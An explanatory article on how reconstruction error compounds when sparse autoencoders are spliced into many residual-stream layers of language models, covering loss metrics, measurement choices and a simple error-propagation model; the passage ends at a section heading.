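# Compounding reconstruction error when sparse autoencoders are spliced into many layers at once

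## What it means to splice a sparse autoencoder into a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models because many of the learned directions match something a person can name, such as mentions of presidents or text about violent conflict. Splicing an SAE into a model means replacing the real activation with the SAE's output and running the rest of the model on it. Because the SAE's output is never exact, the model usually predicts text a little worse. Splicing SAEs into many layers at once can make its predictions much worse, partly because every SAE after the first receives an activation that the earlier ones have already changed.

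### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. The vector starts out as an embedding, a learned set of values for that token. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update on. With $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$,

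$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

The function $f_l$ covers the two parts of a layer: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Attention makes $f_l$ depend on the vectors at earlier positions too, but the notation omits this. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

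This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of layers as reading from a shared stream and adding to it. Unrolling the update gives the form used in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which the final vector equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added. A layer can erase what is already in the stream only by adding something that cancels it, so much of what the stream holds at one depth is still there several layers later. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B and found that a fitted affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from an earlier layer's activation explained a large fraction of the variance at a later one. An error introduced into the stream likewise persists unless later layers cancel it.

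### The autoencoder

In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a test animal, the residual stream has 768 numbers per position. The individual numbers seldom mean much. The working hypothesis behind SAEs is that the model represents far more than 768 features, each as a direction in the 768-dimensional space, and gets away with the overlap because only a few are present on any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

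$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of values $f(x)$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero value by that unit's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned units latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model is thought to have. The distinction is useful because it is an open question whether any given latent matches a real feature.

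What makes most of the values zero is the activation function $\sigma$, and three versions are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training on the sum of the latents' values pushes most of them down to zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

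The choice of activation function affects the errors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty used with ReLU biases every positive value toward zero, so latents that should be active come out too weak. TopK needs no such penalty, and JumpReLU can use one that counts the active latents, however large their values are.

L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is the main setting researchers adjust on an SAE. As L0 approaches the dimension of the activation, reconstruction becomes trivially good because there is hardly any constraint left, and there is no reason to expect the latents to mean anything. Researchers therefore keep L0 low, typically between ten and a few hundred, and accept the resulting reconstruction error.

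### Measuring the error

The reconstruction error is the vector $e = \hat{x} - x$. The usual summary of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always output the average would score 1. Many papers print one minus this number and call it variance explained. The squares make the figure sound better than it is. With 93% of variance explained, the FVU is 0.07, and the square root of that is about 0.26, so the typical error is still a quarter as long as the activation's typical distance from the average.

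FVU also weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much the model relies on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives an extreme case. In many models, a few enormous values, concentrated on a few tokens, put nearly all the variance along a single direction. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. SAEs show much less of this gap when their developers first rescale each activation or discard the extreme ones. FVU alone is therefore a rather poor guide to how splicing in an SAE will affect the model.

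The more direct test is of the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. One extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.72. Losses from different texts or tokenizers are hard to compare, so the relevant measure for an SAE is the increase in loss over the unmodified model on the same text.

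Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence leaves the actual next token out of it and compares two sets of predictions. If $p$ is the unmodified model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over positions. It is zero only when the two agree everywhere. An SAE could make the model luckier on some tokens and unluckier on others, with little change in average loss, and KL divergence would still pick up the difference. Gao and colleagues report both. They found that for a fixed L0, as they made the SAE larger, both measures followed clean power laws in the squared reconstruction error. That is a result about one kind of SAE at one place in a model, and it does not carry over to comparisons between layers, as the next set of numbers makes plain.

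### One splice, step by step

Splicing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a model means replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it and running the rest of the forward pass on that reconstruction. For example, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) provides twelve ReLU SAEs, each with about 25,000 latents, one for the input of each of the model's twelve layers. When the SAE at layer 7 (counting from 0) is spliced in, the model computes layers 7 through 11 from the SAE's reconstruction of layer 7's input.

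The model first runs as usual through layers 0 to 6, which yields a 768-number vector at every token position. The SAE's encoder turns each vector into about 25,000 values, of which on average 57 are non-zero. The decoder adds up the directions corresponding to the non-zero values, plus a constant, to produce a 768-number vector close to the original. This vector replaces the original at every position. Layers 7 to 11 then run on $x + e$ instead of $x$, and since attention moves information between positions, an error on one token can affect the predictions for later tokens. The researcher then computes the loss and compares it with the untouched model's loss.

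In this procedure, everything that layers 0 to 6 contributed at that position has to pass through those 57 latents. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost unless the researcher adds an error term that restores it exactly.

The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3 nats on Bloom's test text. With one SAE in place the loss was between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. Some rows from his table, with the increase worked out:

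| SAE at input of layer | L0 | Variance explained | Loss with SAE (nats) | Increase over 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 3.32 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 57 | 93.1% | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 3.45 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 3.57 | 0.27 |

Bloom gives the base loss to one decimal place, so the increases could be off by up to 0.05 nats. Ignoring that rounding, the increase at layer 7 raises perplexity by about 16%, and the one at layer 11 by about 31%. The SAE at layer 3 reconstructs its activation considerably better than the one at layer 9 but does at least comparable damage. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. Splices in the first two layers did little damage, splices in layers 2 to 4 did markedly more, and the damage then fell again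 with depth, although variance explained was substantial throughout. They speculate that the early-middle layers mix features in a way that is harder to recover.

Bloom's figures hold only for passages of at most 128 tokens, the length he trained the SAEs on. Another researcher who tried to reproduce them on longer passages got far worse losses, and matched Bloom's numbers only after cutting the passages to 128 tokens. This is probably because GPT-2 encodes position with a separate learned vector for each place in the text, and the SAEs weren't trained on the vectors for later places.

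Is 0.15 nats a lot? The best-known answer comes from Gao and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2024. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model, and spliced it in. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the measure that most earlier papers used, the same SAE scored 98.2%. That measure sets the damage from the splice against the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

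$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}.$$

The two results are compatible because zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much. Suppose it adds 10 nats. A score of 98.2% then still leaves an increase of 0.18 nats. Language models need several times more compute for each further small drop in loss, so 0.18 nats can correspond to most of the compute used in training. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison for this reason, and it seems less misleading.

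Both results come from older models and early SAEs. More recently, Zeng and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 64 active latents at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and found that splicing it in increased loss by about 0.10 nats. (Their own method decreases loss, but it uses the true next token to choose where to splice, and a model predicting text does not have that token.) The models, texts and sparsity levels all differ from Bloom's, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.15 doesn't measure progress. But a single splice still increases loss by on the order of a tenth of a nat.

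### Why anyone splices more than one

One SAE at a single layer is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model represents a concept at that depth or steering the model's behaviour by increasing a latent's activation.

To explain how a model computes something, researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of features together with the connections by which earlier ones produce later ones. One example from the discussion of Bloom's release is a latent that is active inside a question beginning with "which". The researchers who found it traced how the model computes it from the word "which" and how it raises the probability of a question mark. Tracing a circuit from input to output requires features at every layer it passes through. A single SAE lists the features in the stream at one depth and doesn't explain the layers before and after it. McDougall and colleagues released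 SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with this use in mind.

If the features at all those layers are supposed to account for the computation, the natural check is to splice in all the SAEs in one forward pass, so that the model runs on those features alone, and see how much of its ability it keeps. Researchers also need several SAEs spliced in at once when they want to switch off related latents at different depths. Poduval and colleagues explain that the first SAE receives the activation it was trained on, but the second receives an activation that the first SAE's error has already changed. This continues up the model, and the inputs can drift further and further from anything in the training data.

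When Bloom published, he had not tried using more than one SAE at a time, and a reader asked whether the errors would add up. The twelve loss increases in his table sum to about 1.7 nats, enough to multiply perplexity by about five. But each increase was measured with the SAE working on a clean activation, and with all twelve SAEs in place, only the first would receive a clean activation.

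## How the loss from several splices at once is defined and measured

Adding up the loss increases that GPT-2 small's twelve SAEs cause individually gives a rough estimate of the increase when all twelve are spliced in at once. Checking this estimate requires a definition of the joint loss increase and a rule for what each SAE takes as input during the forward pass. The choice of rule matters because under one that researchers use, eleven of the twelve SAEs would have no effect on the result.

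### The compound loss increase and the interaction term

Let $S$ be a set of sites in the model. Write $L(S)$ for the cross-entropy loss when an SAE replaces the activation at every site in $S$ during a single forward pass, with each SAE reading whatever the earlier replacements have led to. This is the compound loss. With $L(\varnothing)$ for the unmodified model's loss on the same text, the compound loss increase is

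$$\Delta L(S) = L(S) - L(\varnothing).$$

The term comes from Peter Lai and Stefan Heimersheim, who needed a single score for the quality of all the SAEs in a toy language model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) adopts the term but reports $L(S)$ rather than the increase over the base loss. Comparing the two figures therefore requires subtracting the base loss from $L(S)$.

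The compound loss increase measures how much damage the SAEs do together. It leaves open whether they make each other worse or are just bad one by one. For that we need the interaction term,

$$I(S) = \Delta L(S) - \sum_{l \in S} \Delta L(\{l\}),$$

which Poduval and colleagues call overinteraction. If two SAEs cost 0.2 nats each when spliced alone and 0.7 nats when spliced together, the interaction term is 0.3. A value near zero means that the single-splice costs predict the joint cost by simple addition. A positive value is what people usually have in mind when they talk about errors compounding.

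The interaction term $I(S)$ is hard to interpret without $\Delta L(S)$, because it can be negative even when the spliced model has stopped working. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats. Suppose four SAEs each add 5 nats when spliced alone. The sum is 20 nats, but the joint splice will probably add much less, because the model has so little predictive ability left to lose, and $I(S)$ will then be strongly negative. Poduval and colleagues found large negative values for ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, especially with few active latents, which is also where one would expect single splices to do the most harm.

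### Adding depends on the unit

Suppose three splices raise the loss by 0.3 nats each when made separately and by 0.9 nats when made together. The increases in nats add exactly, so the interaction term is zero. In perplexity, each splice multiplies the value by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, and the three together multiply it by $1.35^3 \approx 2.46$. Someone who added the three 35% increases would predict a 105% increase, or a factor of 2.05, and would report that the joint splice was worse than the sum of its parts.

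The reverse can also happen. If a joint splice multiplied perplexity by exactly 2.05, the errors would look additive when measured as percentage increases in perplexity. In nats, the increase in loss would be 0.72, making the interaction term about −0.18. Both descriptions are correct, so saying that "the errors add" is meaningful only if the scale is specified.

Nats are a sensible choice because a constant factor on the probability of the right token becomes a constant amount of loss. A splice that costs 0.3 nats multiplies that probability, in the geometric mean over tokens, by 0.74. Additivity in nats therefore says that each splice takes the same proportional bite out of the probability whether or not the others are in place. It is still a convention, though, and nothing about transformers guarantees that losses add on this scale. (Switching from nats to bits changes nothing here, since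 it rescales every term by the same factor.)

### What each SAE reads

There are at least three ways to run a forward pass with several SAEs spliced in. The clean input $x_l$ is the activation at site $l$ in the unmodified model, and the altered input $\tilde{x}_l$ is the activation that reaches site $l$ after earlier splices.

In a joint splice, the SAE at each site encodes $\tilde{x}_l$ and writes its reconstruction back into the stream. The model's layers process that reconstruction, and the SAE at the next site encodes the result. The definition of $L(S)$ above uses this procedure, which Poduval and colleagues call sequential-online replacement.

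In a clean-input pass, the researcher runs the unmodified model and records every $x_l$. Each SAE reconstructs its recorded activation. In a second forward pass, the reconstructions replace whatever activations reach their sites. Poduval and colleagues call this teacher-forced replacement, after a method of training sequence models in which the model always receives the correct earlier tokens instead of its own guesses.

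The remaining method keeps the SAEs in the forward pass but adds back what they miss. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) writes each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term $\epsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, which is the reconstruction error with its sign flipped. Adding this term to the reconstruction recovers the original activation exactly.

### Clean inputs screen off all but the last splice

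For SAEs on the residual stream, the clean-input pass is much milder than a joint splice with the accumulated drift removed and the twelve separate errors left in.

Suppose an experiment replaces the activations at sites $l_1 < l_2 < \dots < l_m$ on the residual stream, at every token position. Let $F$ be the layers after site $l_m$, together with the final step that turns the stream into probabilities. $F$ depends only on the stream vectors at $l_m$, over all positions. This holds even though attention in the later layers uses information from earlier positions, because that information is also computed from the stream at $l_m$.

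In the clean-input pass those vectors are $\text{SAE}_{l_m}(x_{l_m})$, so the model's predictions are $F(\text{SAE}_{l_m}(x_{l_m}))$. Now splice in the SAE at $l_m$ alone. Nothing upstream has changed, so it reads $x_{l_m}$, and the predictions are again $F(\text{SAE}_{l_m}(x_{l_m}))$. The two passes give identical outputs on every token, and therefore

$$L_{\text{clean}}(S) = L(\{l_m\}), \qquad I_{\text{clean}}(S) = -\sum_{l \in S,\; l \neq l_m} \Delta L(\{l\}).$$

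The earlier splices disturb the layers between the sites, but the last overwrite erases the disturbance. The interaction term is therefore negative whenever the earlier SAEs' individual loss increases have a positive sum. This follows from arithmetic alone and does not show how the SAEs affect one another. Compounding in the residual stream can appear only when later SAEs receive inputs altered by earlier splices.

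The argument relies on the stream being the only route from early layers to late ones. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) gives the same property as a reason to work with SAEs: the latents at one depth show all the information passing through that cross-section of the model, so any influence between two SAEs has to go through the layers between them. The argument fails for SAEs on the outputs of attention or MLP blocks, which add to the stream without overwriting it. It also fails if the experiment leaves some positions in the middle of the text unspliced, because those positions carry the effects of earlier splices past the last site. Leaving only the first token unspliced is harmless, because a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first position's vector stays clean at every layer if no site alters it.

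Poduval and colleagues compare ordinary SAEs with residualized ones, which encode only the part of an activation that an affine map from the previous site fails to predict. On Pythia-1.4B, with sites at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and 320 active latents per site, the loss under teacher forcing is 2.398 nats with the residualized SAEs, against 2.260 for the unmodified model. Assuming the experiment replaced every position, that gap of 0.138 nats comes from one replacement, at layer 18. The residualized SAEs at the three earlier sites still contribute to it, because the layer-18 reconstruction is built partly from their latents through the affine maps. The paper presents teacher forcing as a way to separate reconstruction quality from error propagation. It does separate them, but for the ordinary SAEs it measures the reconstruction quality of only one of the four, the SAE at layer 18.

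### Error terms and the empty test

Researchers who trace circuits mostly want the model to keep working while they look at it, and error terms give them that. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual recipe, applied to Gemma-2-2B: compute each error term on the clean input, then hold it fixed. At every site the pass writes

$$\text{SAE}_l(\tilde{x}_l) + \epsilon_l(x_l).$$

If no latents are changed, the SAE's output and the error term at the first site sum to exactly $x_l$, because the input there is clean. The next site therefore also receives a clean input, and so does every later site, so the final predictions match those of the original model.

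The arrangement becomes informative when someone switches off a latent. Suppose this changes the stream at a later site from $x$ to $x + \delta$. With the error term fixed, that site writes $x + \text{SAE}(x + \delta) - \text{SAE}(x)$. The change passes through only to the extent that the later SAE's latents respond to it, which is what someone studying connections between latents wants to know.

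Suppose instead that the researcher recomputes the error term during the spliced pass, from the altered input. The site then writes

$$\text{SAE}(\tilde{x}) + \big(\tilde{x} - \text{SAE}(\tilde{x})\big) = \tilde{x}.$$

If the reconstruction error is added back at every site, the SAE cancels out and each site passes on exactly what it received. The compound loss increase would then be zero even for a dictionary of random directions or one that output only zeros, so this measurement cannot test the dictionaries.

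If the error terms are fixed and the latents are left unchanged, the loss increase is again zero for any dictionary, so it doesn't test reconstruction either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes this point about replacement models for frontier-scale systems. These models match the original on a given prompt by construction, and the match includes whatever computation the error terms are doing.

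Measuring how much the latents can do alone requires removing the error terms. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. Although their SAEs left only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many latents it contained. This resembles a joint test, but it scores one grammatical behaviour rather than the loss on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues say that circuit researchers have used error terms to avoid the damage from splicing many SAEs at once, but that this makes the circuits harder to interpret.

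### Twelve SAEs on GPT-2 small

Bloom reports the single-splice loss at every layer for his twelve SAEs. Each SAE raises the loss from its base of about 3.3 nats by at most 0.3. If these increases add, splicing in all twelve raises the loss by at most $12 \times 0.3 = 3.6$ nats, to 6.9. That upper bound would multiply perplexity by about 37, from 27 to nearly 1,000. The individual increases sum to 1.67 nats, which would give a perplexity of about 144.

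These figures are predictions based on twelve separate experiments and the assumption that the interaction term is zero. The purpose of a joint splice is to test that assumption. If the interaction term is positive, the true figure could be higher than 3.6.

For the other two ways of running the pass, no assumption about adding is necessary:

| How the pass runs | Loss increase with all twelve SAEs (nats) | Basis |
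|---|---|---|
| Fixed error terms added back | 0 | Exact by construction |
| Each SAE reads the clean input | 0.27 | Equals the splice at layer 11 alone |
| Each SAE reads the altered input | 1.67 (at most 3.6) | Prediction, if losses add |

A paper could thus report the same twelve dictionaries as perfect, slightly harmful or badly harmful, so a compound loss is nearly meaningless unless the paper states what input each SAE received.

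### Other choices that change the number

The natural way to show compounding is to plot the loss against the number of SAEs. Chen and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B, spacing the SAEs as widely as they could: layer 16 for one SAE; layers 10, 20 and 30 for three; every sixth layer from 6 to 30 for five; every fourth layer from 4 to 28 for seven; and denser sets for ten and fifteen. No set contains the one before it, so each increase in the number of SAEs also moves some of them to different layers. This may partly explain why the loss is lower with seven SAEs than with five.

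Nested sets avoid the problem. If each set is the previous one plus one more site, the difference $\Delta L(S \cup \{l\}) - \Delta L(S)$ is the increase in loss from adding the SAE at site $l$ to the ones already there, and these increases sum to the total. Each increase depends on the order in which sites are added, so nesting also involves an arbitrary choice. Poduval and colleagues compromise in their tests on Gemma-2-9B, placing sites every 4, 6 or 8 layers. All three sets start at layer 2 and end at layer 26, so the ends stay fixed while the spacing varies.

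The first token is often one of the few that carry the enormous activation values described earlier. An experimenter can splice at that position or leave it alone, and the choice probably matters more in a joint splice than in a single one. If every site splices there, the first token's vector passes through every SAE in turn and all later tokens can attend to the result, whereas if every site skips it, they can attend to an unmodified vector at every layer.

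In a related experiment, Delisle and Tan let the single dominant direction bypass the SAE, so that it reached the rest of the model intact. This reduced the loss added by one splice from 0.115 to 0.065 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 11% in each of the eight other models they tried. The effect of the bypass may therefore vary widely between models.

**Context length.** Neuronpedia's catalogue entry for the first of Bloom's SAEs, *0-RES-JB*, lists a context size of 128 tokens. In the attempted replication, the SAEs did poorly beyond that limit. On longer passages of the same kind of text they had trained on, the loss with the layer 1 SAE in place was 6.45 nats instead of Bloom's 3.33, and with the layer 7 SAE it was 4.38 instead of 3.45. The increases over the 3.3-nat base from those two SAEs alone would add up to more than the 3.6 nats that the worked example allows for all twelve.

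Studies report different losses for the same or nearly the same unmodified model. Delisle and Tan report 3.96 nats for GPT-2, while Bloom reports 3.3. For Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan report 3.19, while Poduval and colleagues report 2.26 for a version trained on deduplicated text. These differences are several times larger than the loss that a typical single splice adds. The kind of evaluation text is one likely cause. Passage length may be another, since Delisle and Tan's evaluation has about 69 predictions per passage, and a model predicts less well when it has little preceding text. Subtracting each study's own base loss helps, but an SAE may still do different amounts of damage on web pages and on computer code.

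**Loss or KL divergence.** Let $p$ be the unmodified model's distribution over the next token, $q$ the spliced model's, and $r$ the distribution the text really follows. At one position the expected increase in loss is

$$\sum_v r(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

When $r = p$, this is exactly the KL divergence from the previous section. The two measures differ to the extent that the model's own predictions are inaccurate. Chen and colleagues use both, training their adapted model to minimise KL divergence and reporting cross-entropy loss. KL divergence seems better for measuring whether the SAEs preserve the model's behaviour, but most published figures for several splices at once are losses.

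Measuring the loss with KL divergence also requires choosing a reference model. Fillingham and colleagues cut the connections between pairs of SAEs in a four-layer toy model, weakest first, and measured how far the predictions moved as they cut more. They used both the original model and the spliced model with all connections intact as references. In one of the MLP layers, they compared an ordinary TopK pair with a pair trained under a heavy penalty on connections. The penalised pair scored about 2.6 times worse than the TopK pair against the original model, but about 11 times better against the spliced model, because the spliced model already contains the pair's reconstruction error and the comparison therefore leaves it out.

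## When errors add, multiply or level off: a simple model

The predicted increase of 1.67 nats for splicing all twelve of Bloom's SAEs into GPT-2 small is based on the assumption that each splice does the same damage whether or not the others are in place. A simple model of how an error travels from one splice to the next shows when this assumption holds and how the total changes when it doesn't.

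### The recursion

Number the spliced sites 1, 2, 3 and so on, from input to output. At site $k$, let $x_k$ be the clean input, $\tilde{x}_k$ the altered input, and $d_k$ the total error just after the splice, meaning the SAE's output minus $x_k$. Write $F_k$ for the layers between site $k-1$ and site $k$. In the unmodified model these layers turn $x_{k-1}$ into $x_k$. In the spliced model they receive $x_{k-1} + d_{k-1}$ instead, and the SAE at site $k$ then adds a reconstruction error of its own, $e_k = \text{SAE}_k(\tilde{x}_k) - \tilde{x}_k$. So

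$$d_k = \big[F_k(x_{k-1} + d_{k-1}) - F_k(x_{k-1})\big] + e_k.$$

This is exact. The bracket is the old error in the form in which the layers deliver it. When $d_{k-1}$ is small, the bracket is roughly $J_k d_{k-1}$, where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F_k$. Taking squared lengths gives

$$\lVert d_k\rVert^2 \approx \lVert J_k d_{k-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_k\rVert^2 + 2\langle J_k d_{k-1},\, e_k\rangle.$$

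Now suppose that every stage multiplies the length of an incoming error by the same gain $g$, that every new error has mean squared length $s^2$, and that new errors are uncorrelated with old ones, so that the last term averages to zero. With $D_k$ for the mean squared total error,

$$D_k = g^2 D_{k-1} + s^2, \qquad D_1 = s^2.$$

In a residual stream, the gain is 1 if the error doesn't change the layers' updates, because the stream then carries the error forward unchanged. If the updates change at right angles to the error, the gain is above 1. The gain can fall below 1 only if the updates change in a direction that opposes the error.

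### Ten splices

Unrolling the recursion over $m$ splices gives

$$D_m = s^2\left(1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots + g^{2(m-1)}\right).$$

Each SAE contributes one term. The last contributes the 1, and the first contributes $g^{2(m-1)}$ because its error has passed through every later stage.

With $g^2 = 1$, ten splices give $10s^2$, so the typical error is a little over three times as long as the error from one splice. With $g^2 = 1.5$, errors get 22% longer at each stage and the total is about $113s^2$. The first SAE accounts for a third of this and the last for less than 1%, so improving the early SAEs would help most. With $g^2 = 0.5$, the total is about $2s^2$, and half of it comes from the last SAE. Further splices barely change the total, because $D_m$ approaches a limit of $s^2/(1-g^2)$.

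With few splices, a gain close to 1 is hard to distinguish from a gain of exactly 1. Ten splices give a total of $16s^2$ at $g^2 = 1.1$ and $6.5s^2$ at $g^2 = 0.9$. After thirty splices, the totals are about $164s^2$ and $9.6s^2$, compared with $30s^2$ for a gain of exactly 1.

### Errors that share a direction

The model's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that new errors are uncorrelated with old ones. If each new error instead points in the same direction as the existing error, their lengths add rather than their squared lengths, so the total length after each splice is $g$ times the previous length, plus $s$. At a gain of 1, ten errors of length $s$ have a total length of $10s$ and a squared error of $100s^2$.

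| Squared gain per stage | Uncorrelated errors | Aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 113 | 861 |

The entries are squared errors after ten splices, in units of $s^2$. With ten splices, perfect alignment and no amplification gives about the same error as no alignment and 22% amplification per stage.

Real errors will be somewhere between uncorrelated and perfectly correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$ and the gain is 1, the total squared error is $s^2[m + m(m-1)\rho]$. The second term grows with the square of $m$, so even a weak positive correlation eventually makes up most of the total.

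One likely cause of correlated errors is that reconstructions are systematically too short. The penalty used to train ReLU SAEs makes active latents too weak, which shortens the output on every token. Suppose each of ten SAEs shortens its input by 5%, and the layers in between change nothing. The vector ends up at $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of its original length, an error of 40%. Ten uncorrelated 5% errors would combine to about 16%.

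TopK SAEs avoid the penalty but still have a milder version of the problem. If rescaling an SAE's output can't reduce its squared error, the error must be at right angles to the output, which makes the output shorter than the input (measuring both from the average activation). At an FVU of 0.07, it is about 4% shorter. If the stream barely changed between sites and the errors had nothing else in common, this shortening alone would give errors at different sites a correlation of 0.07 and raise the total for ten splices from $10s^2$ to about $16s^2$.

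SAE errors are probably not independent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE's error is to a significant extent predictable from the activation it came from, and that the outputs of earlier SAEs explain part of it. Independent noise would have neither property. But the errors need not point the same way, and if they tend to oppose each other, the total error can level off. If each new error has length $s$ and a cosine of $-c$ with the accumulated error, and the gain is 1, growth stops once the accumulated error reaches length $s/(2c)$. A cosine of only −0.1 would limit it to five times the length of a single error.

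Work on quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, contains versions of most of these cases. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) derives the sum of variances for a residual stream and notes that a structured bias in the errors keeps accumulating with depth. Its derivation assumes a gain of 1 without saying so. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a worst-case bound that allows for amplification:

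$$\lVert \hat{h}_L - h_L \rVert \le \sum_{l=1}^{L} \varepsilon_l \prod_{m=l+1}^{L} (1 + K_m).$$

Here $\hat{h}_L - h_L$ is the error after $L$ layers, $\varepsilon_l$ is an upper limit on the new error at layer $l$, and $K_m$ is an upper limit on how strongly layer $m$'s update responds to a change in its input. The bound is the aligned case with a gain of $1 + K_m$. Since that gain is never below 1, the bound can't level off even when the real error does.

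*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of rounding a network's state. Rounding and rewriting the whole state at every step generally makes the error grow with the number of steps. Error feedback on the increments, which carries each step's rounding error forward for correction, can keep the error bounded. A joint splice on the residual stream is closer to the first method, because it rewrites the whole state and doesn't carry reconstruction error forward for correction.

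### From squared error to loss

Researchers plot losses, so the model needs a step from $D_m$ to the model's predictions. Let $\Delta z_v$ be the change in the logit of token $v$, the score that the model exponentiates and normalises to get a probability. Let $p$ and $q$ be the predictions before and after splicing. Then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta z}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\Delta z),$$

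where the averages and the variance run over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. There is no first-order term, because KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative. It is therefore at a minimum there, where the slope is zero. While errors are small, logit changes are proportional to the error in the stream, so KL divergence grows with the squared error. In the simple model, ten uncorrelated errors at a gain of 1 then cost ten times as much KL divergence as one, and ten aligned errors cost a hundred times as much.

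In a two-token example, the quadratic approximation is accurate for small errors but overestimates the KL divergence caused by large ones. Suppose the model gives each token a probability of one half, and the error raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount. If each logit changes by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.0050 nats. If each changes by 0.2, it is 0.0199 nats, almost exactly four times as much. For a change of 2, the quadratic formula gives 2 nats, but the true value is 1.33. For a change of 4, the formula gives 8 nats, and the true value is 3.31.

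Cross-entropy loss behaves differently. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, give an exact formula for the change in each token's log-probability. Averaging it over the distribution $r$ that the text really follows gives the expected increase in loss:

$$\Delta L = \sum_v \big(p(v) - r(v)\big)\,\Delta z_v \;+\; \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The sum on the right is first-order in the logit changes and vanishes when $p = r$. To first order in the error, it also averages out if errors are equally likely to push the logits either way in any given context. Biased errors keep it from averaging out. For example, reconstructions that are too short on every token shrink the earlier layers' contributions relative to what the later layers add.

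The first-order term can also be negative, in which case the change in loss understates the damage to the model's predictions. Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded the weights in all 64 layers of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. Loss on web text rose by 0.019 nats while the KL divergence was 0.045 nats, so the first-order term was −0.026 nats. It was −0.056 nats on Wikipedia text and −0.039 nats on school mathematics problems. The original model may have been overconfident on these texts and may have benefited from slightly less confident predictions. In all three cases the first-order term was about half the size of the KL divergence or larger, so KL divergence is the better measure for testing how errors accumulate.

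### Amplification does not create an interaction term

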